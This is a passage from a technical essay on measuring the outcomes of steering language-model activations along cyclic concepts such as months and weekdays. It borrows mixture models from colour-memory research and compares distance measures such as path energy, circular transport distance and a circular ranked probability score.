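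This average is the second trigonometric moment. In general, the p-th moment of the errors Δ_i is an arrow with the coordinates

a_p = (1/n) Σ cos(pΔ_i)

b_p = (1/n) Σ sin(pΔ_i)

The length of the first moment is R. Statisticians often measure the angles from the mean direction, but guessing and split answers have no mean direction, so here we have to measure them from the target.

The second moment has a length of 1 for answers split between June and December only because those months are exactly opposite. If the source is four months from the target and the answers divide evenly between the two, the second moment has a length of 0.5, and the third reaches 1 because three times 120° is a full turn. If the source is five months away, the first moment to reach 1 is the twelfth, which can't identify a split because it is 1 for any set of months. The first six moments together determine the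 share of every month, but a table of twelve counts also gives these shares and is easier to read.

### When an unchanged answer looks like a guess

Most experiments combine many pairs of source and target, which creates a problem that no moment of the error distribution can solve. Suppose an edit succeeds in half the trials and does nothing in the rest, and each of the eleven other months is the target equally often. The unchanged answers then miss the target by one to eleven months, counting forward, with each distance equally common. A histogram of the errors has 50% at zero and 4.5% at every other step.

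Now suppose a second edit succeeds in 45.5% of trials and makes the model guess in the remaining 54.5%. One guess in twelve hits the target by luck, so its histogram also has 50% at zero and 4.5% at each other value. Any score that uses only the distance from the target gives both edits the same value. Also measuring each answer's distance from its source value distinguishes them, because the first edit leaves 50% of the answers at the source and the second only 4.5%.

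### Mixture models of memory

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying how people remember colours. Zhang and Luck (2008), in *Discrete fixed-resolution representations in visual working memory*, showed participants three or six coloured squares for 0.1 seconds. After a 0.9-second blank, they reported the colour of one square by clicking on a wheel of 180 colours.

The researchers assumed that people either remember the colour with some blur or have no information and click anywhere. The observed errors are then a mixture of a von Mises peak and a flat part. *mixtur*, a paper on software for such experiments, writes the model as

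p(θ̂) = (1 − p_u) · φ_κ(θ̂ − θ) + p_u / 2π

Here θ is the true colour and θ̂ the reported one, both as angles, φ_κ is the von Mises curve, and p_u is the share of guesses.

With eight participants and 150 trials each per condition, the share of remembered colours fell from 0.84 for three squares to 0.41 for six, so participants remembered the colours of about two and a half squares in both cases. The width of the peak did not differ significantly (20.8° for three squares and 23.3° for six).

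A single measure of spread would have suggested that memory was twice as blurred for six squares as for three, when according to the model people remembered a smaller share of the squares about equally well. The flat part adds nothing to the average arrow, so R is the share remembered times the R of the peak. That comes to about 0.79 for three squares and 0.38 for six, which correspond to circular standard deviations of 40° and 80°.

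In a further experiment, Zhang and Luck covered the squares' positions with other coloured patterns. When the patterns appeared 110 milliseconds after the squares instead of 340, the share remembered fell sharply but the width did not change. When an intervention changes one parameter but not the other, that is some evidence that the two measure different things.

Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009), in *The precision of visual working memory is set by allocation of a shared resource*, added a part for answers that report the wrong square:

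p(θ̂) = p_t · φ_κ(θ̂ − θ) + p_n · (1/m) Σ φ_κ(θ̂ − θ_j) + p_u / 2π

The θ_j are the colours of the m other squares, and the three weights p_t, p_n and p_u add up to 1. Without the middle term, a participant who remembers the wrong square looks like someone guessing, because the colours of the squares vary independently.

### Parts for target, source, guessing and everything else

In steering, the source value takes the place of the wrong square. A language model also has an option that the colour wheel rules out, which is to give an answer outside the cycle. With M for the total probability of the concept's values, as before, a mixture for a cycle with period P is

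p(k) = M · [w_T · g(k − T) + w_S · g(k − S) + w_U / P]

p(outside) = 1 − M

T and S are the target and source values. The weights of target, source and guessing are w_T, w_S and w_U, and they add up to 1. The function g describes how answers scatter around a peak. It could be a von Mises curve evaluated at whole steps and rescaled so that its values add up to 1.

No published steering study appears to have fitted such a mixture to its outputs. The closest practice is to keep a class for the remaining probability. When Gupta and colleagues measure changes in behaviour, they use seven classes for the weekdays and an eighth for all other tokens, a method they took from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

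Probability on tokens outside the concept should count as a separate kind of failure because it calls for a different fix. Suppose an edit reaches the target in 40% of trials. If the output is still the source in the other 60%, the edit may be too weak. If the other 60% are commas and word fragments, it is probably too strong.

But a high share outside the concept isn't always a sign of damage. Day names can have little probability in ordinary sentences even without steering, so M has to be compared with its value for the unsteered model on the same prompts. Some answers also only seem to fall outside the concept. "Jun" still means June, and "the" may be the start of "the sixth month". Counting abbreviations as part of the concept and letting the model write a few more words resolves most such cases.

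An answer outside the cycle has no angle, so we have to assign it an error before including it in the mean. The average error of a random guess, which is three months for the calendar, seems reasonable. Using that value prevents an edit from improving its score by making the model stop naming months.

### Fitting the parts by hand

The following constructed counts come from 300 trials with February as the source and June as the target.

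| Answer | Count | Answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | July | 17 |
| February | 53 | August | 5 |
| March | 11 | September | 5 |
| April | 5 | October | 5 |
| May | 17 | November | 5 |
| June | 101 | December | 5 |
| | | Outside the months | 60 |

April and August to December are at least two steps from both peaks, and each of these months has 5 answers. If guesses spread evenly, every month must contain about 5 of them, or 60 in all. Subtracting 5 from each month leaves 6, 48 and 6 around February, which are the 60 answers from the source part, and 12, 96 and 12 around June, which are the 120 from the target part. Another 60 answers are outside the concept. In the model's notation, M is 0.8, w_T is 0.5, and w_S and w_U are 0.25 each. Within each peak, 80% of the answers are exact and 10% fall in each neighboring month.

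The 240 answers that name a month have a mean error of 1.85 months, or 2.08 if the other 60 answers are included as guesses. Both means are well below the 3 months expected from guessing and the 4 months expected from an edit with no effect. A reader can't tell from either mean that the edit had no effect in a fifth of all trials and broke the model in two fifths.

Real counts would not fit so neatly, so an analyst would use maximum likelihood, usually through the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts from assumed weights and calculates how likely each answer is to have come from each part. With equal weights and the peak shape above, a June answer has a 91% chance of coming from the target part and a 9% chance of being a lucky guess. Averaging these chances over all answers gives new weights, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the weights settle. In the example,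 the chance that a June answer came from the target part ends at 96/101, or 95%. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so analysts normally try several starting points, as *Failure of self-consistency in the discrete resource model of visual working memory* does when refitting older colour and orientation data.

The estimate of guessing depends mostly on the 30 answers in the six months away from the peaks. That number would vary by about 5 by chance, which gives w_U a 95% range of roughly 0.17 to 0.33. With a tenth of the data, the range would be 0 to about 0.5, and we could no longer tell from the fit whether the model guessed at all.

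### An average of two directions, or a choice of one

Mixture models assume that each answer comes from a single component. But steering might produce a compromise, so that a model pushed from February towards June answers April. *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction* (Nichols and Newsome, 2002) tested for this in monkeys. The method resembles steering because the experimenters changed the activity of neurons directly and recorded what the animal then reported. Such experiments intervene on neurons because some neurons may carry information that later stages never use, as the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) explains.

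*A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* (Liu and Wang, 2008) describes and simulates the task. A monkey watched dots move inside a ring for one second, then looked at the point on the ring towards which they had moved. 80% of the dots moved together in one of eight directions, 45° apart, so the motion was easy to see. On some trials, an electrode stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area that respond to a particular direction of motion.

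Earlier experiments made monkeys choose between fixed alternatives, which hides any answer in between. A logit difference between source and target also hides intermediate answers.

Nichols and Newsome used the median answer for the dots alone and the median answer for stimulation with randomly moving dots as the edges of a wedge. Their index, R (unrelated to the mean resultant length), is the share of answers inside the wedge when the dots and the stimulation act together, divided by 0.5. If the monkey averages the two directions, all answers fall inside and the index is 2. If it chooses one direction on each trial, the answers scatter around the two edges, so about half fall inside and the index is about 1.

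Neurons whose preferred directions differed by as much as 140° could still act together to shape the monkeys' answers, as averaging predicts. Neurons with nearly opposite preferences seemed to compete, with one direction determining the answer. Stimulation affected the monkeys' judgments even though the dots moved clearly, and also when the monkeys answered with a hand movement instead of an eye movement.

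Liu and Wang report that the monkeys' index levelled off between the two extremes at intermediate angles, and that the simulated network had a similar plateau at about 1.35. The network's output was close to one of the two directions on some trials and an average of them on others. With dots at 200° and stimulation at 90°, three example trials ended near 90°, near 200° and at 174°.

The index can't distinguish true averages from choices of one direction that the other pulled slightly inwards, so 1.35 doesn't mean 35% averaging and 65% choosing. In the simulations, once the directions were more than 100° apart, fewer than a tenth of the trials ended more than 10° from both, so many answers inside the wedge must have been choices pulled inwards. A histogram can separate these from true averages.

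With months or weekdays, many answers fall exactly on the edges of the wedge, so the index needs a different form, such as a comparison of answers just inside the wedge with answers just outside it. In the worked example, March has as many answers as January, May has as many as July, and April has no more than the background. The edit therefore split the answers between February and June, with no sign of a shift towards the months in between. The mean direction of all the month answers is exactly May, which would wrongly suggest that steering had stopped one month short of June.

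Language models may have a similar tendency to choose, at least for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied how strongly the wording favoured each day, and recorded the activation at the final full stop. As the wording became more balanced, the activations stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than along it from one day to the other. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angular distance from the nearest day hardly changed (0.19 and 0.22 days).

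Averaging the two groups of activations would have given a point between the days, where few activations lay. The experiment measured activations during ordinary reading, so it doesn't show that steered outputs behave the same way, but it is a good reason to look at individual trials before interpreting an average.

### How far to trust the parts

A mixture is hard to fit to weekdays because there are only seven of them. If the source is three days from the target, the two values and their neighbours take up six days, leaving only one from which to estimate guessing. If source and target are adjacent, the parts of the mixture can be impossible to separate. Suppose the source is Wednesday, the target is Thursday, and the answers are 30% Wednesday and 70% Thursday. The edit may have done nothing in 30% of trials, or it may have had an effect in every trial but fallen a day short in 30% of them.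 More trials with the same pair would not distinguish these explanations, but trials with a pair three days apart would, because unchanged answers stay at the source while answers that fall short land next to the target.

The model also has no component for the late answers in the opening example. *Neural interactions in working memory explain decreased recall precision* lets the centre of the target peak move, and so detected similar colours pushing each other apart in memory. A model of steering needs a movable centre too. But if every target is four months after its source, a target peak that has moved back four months is identical to a source peak, so the experimenter has to vary the distance between source and target.

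The flat part causes the most trouble because it includes whatever the peaks don't fit. Suppose half the answers hit the target month exactly and the other half scatter widely around it, following a von Mises distribution with κ = 1. None of these answers are guesses, but the month opposite the target still receives 1.2% of them. Subtracting an even background at that level would classify 12 × 1.2%, or about 15%, of the answers as guesses.

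Memory researchers have argued over this for years. *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory* points out that the estimated precision depends on the width of a peak whose shape the analyst assumes. According to *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound*, few later studies reproduced the sharp levelling-off in width at three items that Zhang and Luck took as a sign of a fixed capacity. The paper offers another explanation for an upper limit on the width, based on how neurons encode values. *Failure of self-consistency* fitted the two-part mixture to eight studies and concluded that the theory of a fixed number of memory slots contradicts itself.

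*Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* provides the most direct evidence. An earlier study had found that errors were spread almost evenly for the items people reported last, as if they were guessing. In the new experiments, errors peaked around zero for every number of items and every position in the reporting order, so people knew something about the colour on at least some trials.

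These disputes are mainly about whether a flat part corresponds to a separate state of having no memory. Someone evaluating steering can avoid much of that question by measuring the parts directly. The unsteered run gives the source part. Replacing the activation with its average over all prompts, as Engels and colleagues did, shows how the model answers when it has lost the information about the month. That distribution need not be flat. For example, a damaged model might prefer "May", which is also a common verb. If the guessing part were assumed to be flat, some of these guesses would be counted as successful steering whenever May was the target. Using the measured distribution in place of 1/P removes this error.

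For weekdays and months, it seems best to start by counting how many answers name the target, the source, another value, or something outside the concept. In the worked example these counts are 101, 53, 86 and 60. The mixture divides the 86 other months into 36 near misses and 50 guesses, but this split depends on the assumed shape of the peaks. Counts work less well for hue or longitude because hardly any answer matches the target exactly, so an analyst needs either a fitted peak or a fixed tolerance to decide what counts as a hit.

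## Comparing whole output distributions and the path between them

Linear steering and ring steering end at the same activation, so scoring only the final answer can't distinguish them. At points along the path, the model's output is often a mixture of several days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, compares the two methods along the whole path using distances between output distributions.

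### Fifty points between two days

Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They used 49 weekday questions and 84 month questions, plus questions about letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which are not cyclic. For each output distribution, they summed the probabilities of each day's spellings and put the remaining probability into an "other" class.

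To fit the ring, they averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, reduced these averages to 64 principal components, and drew a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through them. Each point on this ring stands for an answer, not for the day named in the question. They also averaged the unsteered output distributions for each answer and drew a second closed curve through those averages to represent the model's usual outputs.

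For each pair of values, they placed 50 points along the straight line and 50 along the fitted ring, inserted each point into the same 16 questions, and recorded the outputs. They used all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and a random sample of 50 pairs for each of the other tasks.

Ring steering moved the probability through neighbouring days in order. Linear steering often made it jump between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single day.

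### Path energy

The measures in the study start from the overlap between two distributions p and q:

B = Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

B is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no value in common. Two distances follow from it:

Hellinger distance: d_H = √(1 − B)

Bhattacharyya distance: d_B = −ln B

The Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1. It equals the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2, which makes it convenient for drawing curves through distributions. The Bhattacharyya distance is nearly the square of the Hellinger distance when both are small, but it grows without limit as the overlap between the two distributions vanishes.

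The path energy adds up the Bhattacharyya distances from the 50 outputs p_t to the nearest point q on the output curve:

E = Σ_t min_q d_B(p_t, q)

A low energy means that the outputs stayed close to the model's usual ones. These are the averages over pairs, with standard errors:

| Task | Linear steering | Ring steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
| Months | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.01 |
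| Letters | 6.95 ± 0.27 | 2.42 ± 0.07 |
| Ages | 13.49 ± 0.29 | 5.21 ± 0.09 |

The energy of linear steering is about 2.8 times as high on average, and the difference is statistically significant in every task.

Dividing the weekday energies by 50, the number of points, gives the average distance per point. For linear steering this is 0.019, which is what would result if 3.7% of the probability had gone to values that the usual output gives none. For ring steering the corresponding share is 1.4%. These deviations are small on average, but a few points could have much larger ones. Five points with 31% of the probability misplaced and 45 perfect ones would also give linear steering's energy of 0.93. A plot of the distance at each point would show whether the deviation is spread evenly or concentrated in a few points.

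### What a low energy can mean

An edit that does nothing has a very low energy, because the model keeps giving its usual answer at all 50 points. Steering that ends at the wrong day can also have a low energy, as long as the model gives its usual output for that day. The energy is higher when an output is too certain. Suppose the model's usual output for June is 60% June and 20% each for May and July. A steered output with 100% on June then has a distance of about 0.26, while the usual output for July has a distance of zero, even if the target was June.

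Oozeer, Raval and colleagues met this problem in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* when they tested a new method on the same four tasks. On ages, their method gave the target an average probability of 0.79 at the end of the path, compared with 0.14 for linear and ring steering. Yet its path energy was higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.19 and 0.21 for the other two. They attribute the lower energies to the older methods mostly failing to steer and so staying close to where they started. Any report of path energy therefore needs to include the target's probability at the end of the path.

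The energy also doesn't depend on the order of the 50 outputs, because it scores each one separately. It therefore doesn't penalize a sudden jump from the usual Monday output to the usual Thursday output, and linear steering scores badly only where it produces unusual mixtures on the way.

The output curve determines which outputs count as usual, but it is interpolated from only seven averages, one for each day of the week. An even mixture of Monday and Tuesday may lie close to the curve even if the model never gives such an answer on its own, and Gupta and colleagues caution that points between the days may have no meaning for the model. The averages also leave out natural variation. In a further experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding larger numbers of days made the model's output less certain, and that the averages for different ranges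 of numbers formed several rings instead of one. An uncertain output can therefore be natural and still lie far from a single average curve.

### A difference besides the path

The two methods in the main experiment followed different paths and also replaced different amounts of the activation. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers, while ring steering replaced only the 64 leading components and kept the rest of the current question's activation. The modified activations therefore differ slightly even at the two ends, where the paths meet, and this could account for part of the gap in energy.

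Oozeer and colleagues restricted both methods to the same 64 components. As expected, the two then had identical scores at the end of the path. Their energies were also almost the same, at 0.1014 for linear and 0.1011 for ring steering on weekdays, and 0.1116 and 0.1152 on months. (These values are probably on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so only comparisons within a study are safe.)

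This near tie is only weak evidence against the original result because the steering rarely worked. A weekday was the most probable token at only 4% of the points on the linear paths and 5% on the ring paths, which left little for the shape of the path to affect. The failure is puzzling because ring steering in the original study moved the model through the days smoothly. The experiments used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions and many paraphrased questions, either of which could be responsible. Repeating the original experiment with linear steering confined to the 64 components would settle whether the ring itself lowers the energy.

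The new method did much better on weekdays. Its energy was 0.0085, and the most probable token was a weekday at every point on the path. The method replaces the whole activation and follows a path computed by a small network. The researchers trained this network to reproduce Hellinger distances between outputs, so the low energy is partly a result of training on nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

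### Do the two rings match?

Wurgaft and colleagues also asked whether distances along the fitted ring match distances along the output curve. They measured both distances for many pairs of points and calculated the correlation. For comparison, they correlated straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

| | Along the fitted ring | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
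| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The straight-line correlations are too low to be explained by the circular shape alone. On a perfect flat circle with evenly spaced values, the straight-line distance between two values correlates with the distance around the circle at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.97 for months. The correlation of 0.53 for months therefore suggests that their ring is uneven or bends through further dimensions.

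The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence of a cyclic order in the outputs than it seems, because both curves pass through the days in calendar order. If a model always gave one day a probability of 100%, its seven possible outputs would all be equally far apart, so the distances between them would not show which days are neighbours. A smooth closed curve through them in calendar order would still have seven equal arcs, by symmetry. Distances along it would therefore count the days between two outputs and correlate strongly with distances along the ring. The study also observed that the probability left over from the main answer goes mostly to neighbouring days, which is better evidence that the outputs themselves have a cyclic order.

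Gupta and colleagues used a test on activations that could also work for outputs. They looked for the shortest closed tour through the average activations for the seven days and checked that it visited the days in calendar order. This order is unlikely to occur by chance because there are 360 possible tours, and the distances do not depend on a curve drawn through the points.

The most informative experiment in the original study worked backward from outputs to activations. The researchers chose 20 evenly spaced distributions on the output curve between two values and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started with a straight line between the two average activations and repeatedly adjusted this path to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the chosen distributions. It could change only 32 components and did not use the fitted ring.

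The resulting paths bent towards the ring. An R² based on each point's distance from the ring path was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for a straight line. This is decent evidence that the ring matters for the output, since the search could have found quite different activations with the same effect. However, some agreement was likely because the chosen outputs pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, and the most obvious way to make the model answer Tuesday is to move its activation towards the Tuesday average. The R² also uses the nearest point on the ring path, so it doesn't test whether the two paths progress at the same rate.

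### Distances that respect the cycle

The Hellinger distance between an output with all its probability on January and one with all its probability on February is 1, the same as if the second output were all on July. The distance depends on the cyclic order of the months only through the small leftover probabilities that both outputs give to the same months. In the following constructed example, the reference output gives 60% to June and 20% each to May and July, and the steered outputs have the same shape centered on another month.

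| Steered output centred on | Hellinger | Bhattacharyya | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0 | 0 | 0 months |
| July | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1 month |
| August | 0.89 | 1.61 | 2 months |
| September | 1 | Infinite | 3 months |
| December | 1 | Infinite | 5.2 months |

The first two distances reach their maximum at September, where the distributions no longer overlap. The transport distance in the last column continues to grow. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a probability of 1 by one month counts as one unit of work. The distance for December is 5.2 instead of 6 because part of the probability can move fewer than six months. For example, May's share can move back to January and July's forward to November, four months each.

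Delon, Rabin and Gousseau (2009), in *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications*, give a simple formula for it. They used the distance to compare images by their hues. Let F_p(k) be the total probability that p gives to all values up to and including k, and F_q(k) the same for q. Then

T(p, q) = Σ_k |F_p(k) − F_q(k) − m|

where m is the median of the differences F_p(k) − F_q(k). Each difference is the amount of probability that has to cross the boundary after month k if none may cross the seam between December and January. Subtracting m sends that much probability round the other way, and the median is the amount that minimises the total work.

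In the December example from the discussion of wraparound bias, the output is 20% November, 60% December and 20% January, and the target is 100% December. The cumulative differences are 0.2 for each month from January to October, 0.4 for November and 0 for December. Without subtracting m, they add up to 2.4 months, the same wrong value that the linear error gave. Their median m is 0.2, and subtracting it leaves absolute differences of 0.2 each for November and December and 0 for the other months. These add up to 0.4 months, the correct value.

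*The Statistics of Circular Optimal Transport* (2021) calls m the level median and warns against confusing it with the median of the data. For continuous quantities such as hue, the sum becomes an integral, as in *Wasserstein projection estimators for circular distributions* (2025).

When the target is a single value, all the probability has to move there, so the transport distance equals the mean angular error. It adds information beyond that error when the reference is a distribution, such as the model's unsteered output on a prompt that leads to the target. It could also replace the Bhattacharyya distance in the path energy, which would then be measured in months or days.

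The "other" class has no place on the cycle, but its distance from every month can be set to three months, the value assigned earlier to answers outside the concept. Any smaller distance would make "other" a short cut between opposite months, which are six months apart. The formula no longer applies with this extra class, but standard linear programming software solves such small problems quickly.

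Delon and colleagues point out that other costs are possible and conclude that the choice should depend on the kind of disturbance expected. If every move has the same cost, the transport distance is the total share of probability that differs, which is similar to exact match. A cost of 1 for neighbouring values and 2 for all others lies between this and the distance around the cycle. For steering, the distance around the cycle suits outputs that shift by a few steps, while a capped cost keeps a few answers on the opposite side of the cycle from dominating the score.

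### A score for uncertain outputs

Weather forecasters have a related measure for predictions of wind direction. Grimit, Gneiting and colleagues (2006), in *The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Circular Variables*, define it as

C(P, θ) = E[α(Θ, θ)] − ½ E[α(Θ, Θ*)]

Here θ is the observed direction, Θ and Θ* are two independent draws from the forecast distribution P, and α is the distance between two directions, measured the shorter way around the circle. The first term is the mean angular error. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which measures how widely the forecast spreads. Lower scores are better, and if the forecast is a single direction, the score equals its angular error.

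For steering, P is the output distribution and θ is the target. The table gives the score for constructed month outputs, including the three discussed earlier that all have a mean error of three months. The last column replaces α with the straight-line distance between points on a circle of radius 1.

| Output | Mean angular error | Half the spread | Circular score | Straight-line version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
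| All on the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% target, 20% each neighbour | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| All one month late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Spread evenly over the year | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| All three months late | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Half target, half opposite month | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The circular score distinguishes the late output from the other two, but guessing and an even split between opposite months tie at 1.5. Grimit and colleagues proved that the score is proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Pathak and colleagues explain that other forecasts may still do equally well. The straight-line version rules out such ties, and in the table it separates the split from guessing.

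The subtraction makes sense for forecasts, where admitting uncertainty is better than being confidently wrong. It is less suitable when steering has one fixed target. Guessing scores 1.5, which is better than the 2 scored by an output that is always two months late, even though the late output may need only a smaller rotation. For a single target, the mean angular error together with R seems more useful.

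The score is more appropriate when the model should be uncertain. Suppose the reference is again the unsteered output of 60% June, 20% May and 20% July. The evaluator calculates the score with each of these months as the target, then averages the results, weighted by the reference's probabilities. A steered output that matches the reference scores 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, which is better than the 0.4 for an output with 100% on June. The mean angular error alone would be 0.64 for the matching output and 0.4 for the other, so it would favour steering that makes the model overconfident.

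An evaluator who estimates the spread from sampled answers instead of the probabilities should exclude pairs that compare a sampled answer with itself, as Pathak and colleagues do. Including these pairs makes small samples look too concentrated, as it does with R.

### Order, direction and turns

None of these distances alone describes the route. To describe it, an evaluator can list the most probable value at each point of the path, remove repetitions, and examine the resulting sequence. All the constructed sequences below start at Monday and end at Thursday. Moves forward through the week count as positive, and each move takes the shorter way round.

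| Sequence | In-between days visited | Largest move | Net movement | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu | 2 of 2 | 1 | +3 | 3 |
| Mon, Thu | 0 of 2 | 3 | +3 | 3 |
| Mon, Wed, Tue, Thu | 2 of 2 | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Mon, Sun, Sat, Fri, Thu | 0 of 2 | 1 | −4 | 4 |
| One full week forward, then on to Thu | 2 of 2 | 1 | +10 | 10 |

Every row has the same final answer and could have a path energy close to zero, so the rows differ only in their route. The largest move can be used to detect jumps, and a path has backtracked if its total movement is greater than the absolute value of its net movement. Dividing the net movement by the period gives the number of turns, which is 0.43 for the first three rows, −0.57 for the fourth and 1.43 for the last.

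Oozeer and colleagues report the share of in-between values that become the most probable token at some point. For weekdays, the share was 37% with ring steering and 63% with their own method. For months, it was 82% and 50%, respectively. The share doesn't depend on the order in which the values appear, so the first and third rows of the table would both score 100%. It is also undefined for neighbouring values, which have nothing between them.

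The same study measures the length of the output path by adding up the Hellinger distances between successive outputs. A long path is hard to interpret without knowing the sequence of outputs. If the outputs are nearly certain, each smooth change from one value to another adds about 1.11 to the length, so an orderly path through many values has to be long. The researchers treat ring steering's length of 8.1 on ages as a sign that it overshoots. But the same paths visited 95% of the in-between ages, so the length seems more likely to come from moving through the ages in order.

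Direction matters because the requested path need not be the shorter one. In the demonstration that accompanies *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's summary of its original study, ring steering moves the output from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. That takes four steps, while going back through Sunday and Saturday would take three. An evaluator who assumed the shorter path would expect Sunday and Saturday and count neither as visited. The expected sequence should therefore come from the path the experimenter requested.

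These measures depend on having enough points. If the output changes by three months between two neighbouring points, adding points between them can show whether it jumped or moved quickly through the intermediate months. Tracking the mean direction of each output instead of its most probable value gives a more gradual path, but that path can pass through months that the model never outputs, as in the earlier example of answers split between February and June.

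Each path should also be labeled with the steered layer, because Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes when steering close to the output and step-like changes when steering in early layers.

### Short paths and long paths

Published energies average over pairs that are one day apart and pairs that are three days apart, although the two methods hardly differ for the first kind. On a flat circular ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two values d steps apart lies at a distance of

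cos(πd / P)

from the centre. For weekdays this is 0.90 for neighbours, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. For months it falls from 0.97 for neighbours to 0 for opposite months, where the line passes through the centre. The real rings are not perfectly flat or even, but a short line should still stay closer to the ring than a long one.

Splitting the original study's results by the distance between days would help to show, without new experiments, whether the shape of the path causes the difference in energy. If it does, the gap should be small for neighbouring days and much larger for days three apart. Because a third of the 42 weekday pairs are neighbours, the published average would then understate the advantage of ring steering on long paths. A gap of similar size at all distances would suggest another cause, such as replacing the whole activation in one method and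 only 64 components in the other.

For the months of the year, the random sample of 50 pairs contains only about nine pairs at each distance from one to five, and four or five pairs of opposite months. Running all 132 ordered pairs would give steadier averages. The opposite pairs should have their own row in the results, because the two paths around the ring are equally long and the experimenter has to choose one.

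## Whether the output turns as far as the intervention asks

In a constructed example, an experimenter steers a model forward from January by increasing amounts. Steering toward April gives March, and steering toward July gives May. The response curve, which plots the achieved rotation against the requested rotation, shows that the output always turns two thirds as far as requested. The angular errors alone, one month and two months, would make this single fault look like two.

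The experimenter sets the requested rotation φ. The achieved rotation ψ is how far the output has moved from the source value, added up in signed moves from one request to the next so that it can exceed half a turn. A straight line summarises the curve:

ψ = a + b · φ

With perfect steering, the slope b is 1 and the offset a is 0. The slope in the example is 2/3, so requesting a larger rotation might make up for the shortfall. A nonzero offset means the edit moves the output even when the requested rotation is zero, for instance because the edit also replaces other parts of the activation.

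In ring steering, a full lap leaves the activation unchanged, so the output must return to its source value and the achieved rotation over the lap must be a whole number of turns. A slope of 2/3 therefore cannot persist all the way round. Somewhere the output has to catch up with the requested rotation or fall back to January. The number of turns per lap is worth reporting separately. It is 1 if the output follows the requested rotation round the year, and 0 if the output only moves away from January and then back.

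A fitted line is poor at detecting steps. Suppose the output stays on each weekday until the requested rotation is halfway to the next one, and then jumps. The line still explains 1 − 1/P² of the variance, where P is the number of values in the cycle, which is 98% for weekdays. Steps are easier to detect from the share of the achieved rotation that occurs in the middle half of the gaps between values. This share is 50% for a steady response and 100% for sharp steps.

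The way an experimenter reads the output can create steps or hide them. Recording only the most probable day always creates steps, so the map that Engels and colleagues made of Mistral's top answers would show sectors even if the probabilities changed gradually. Using the mean direction of the output probabilities avoids this problem, but converting logits to probabilities still sharpens transitions. If the logit difference between two days falls steadily from 10 to −10, the earlier day's share drops from 88% to 12% within the middle fifth of the path. Averaging over prompts can hide steps, because the average curve is smooth if each prompt produces a sudden jump at a different point. The experimenter should therefore plot the prompts separately.

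### Circular and linear quantities

The right regression depends on which of the two quantities wraps around. In Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year experiment, neither did.

| Input | Outcome | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Strength of a push, birth year | Ordinary regression or rank correlation |
| Linear | Circular | Strength of a push, month | Regression on the unwrapped angle |
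| Circular | Linear | Angle of the activation, happiness score | Regression on the angle's sine and cosine |
| Circular | Circular | Requested rotation, month | Mean direction and R of ψ − φ |

Speech models provide an example of a linear input with a circular outcome. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) averaged the models' activations for spoken words of equal duration and projected the averages onto a plane. The averages moved along a rough circle from the start of the word to its end.

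The researchers unwrapped the angle and fitted a line with no intercept to predict from it how much of the word had elapsed. The inverse of the line's slope is the expected angle at the end of the word, which they divided by a full turn to get a completion percentage. In HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech, the fit had an R² of 0.983, and all ten trained models completed roughly one turn per word. R² measures how steadily the angle advances, while the completion percentage measures how much of a full turn it makes. A steering study could report both measures, using the strength of the edit instead of elapsed time.

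Predicting the input from the angle, instead of the angle from the input, exaggerates completion when the points scatter around the line. The exaggeration is below 2% at an R² of 0.983, but it would matter if the steering results were noisy. Naowarat and colleagues also point out that their measures do not distinguish a circle from some spirals, because neither uses the distance from the centre.

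Unwrapping fails if the output moves by half a cycle or more between neighbouring inputs. The analyst can then try many slopes b and choose the one for which the angles ψ − b · x agree best, as measured by their mean resultant length, where x is the linear input. The range of slopes needs a limit because, with evenly spaced inputs, adding one full turn per step to the slope fits the data equally well.

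### When the angle goes in and a score comes out

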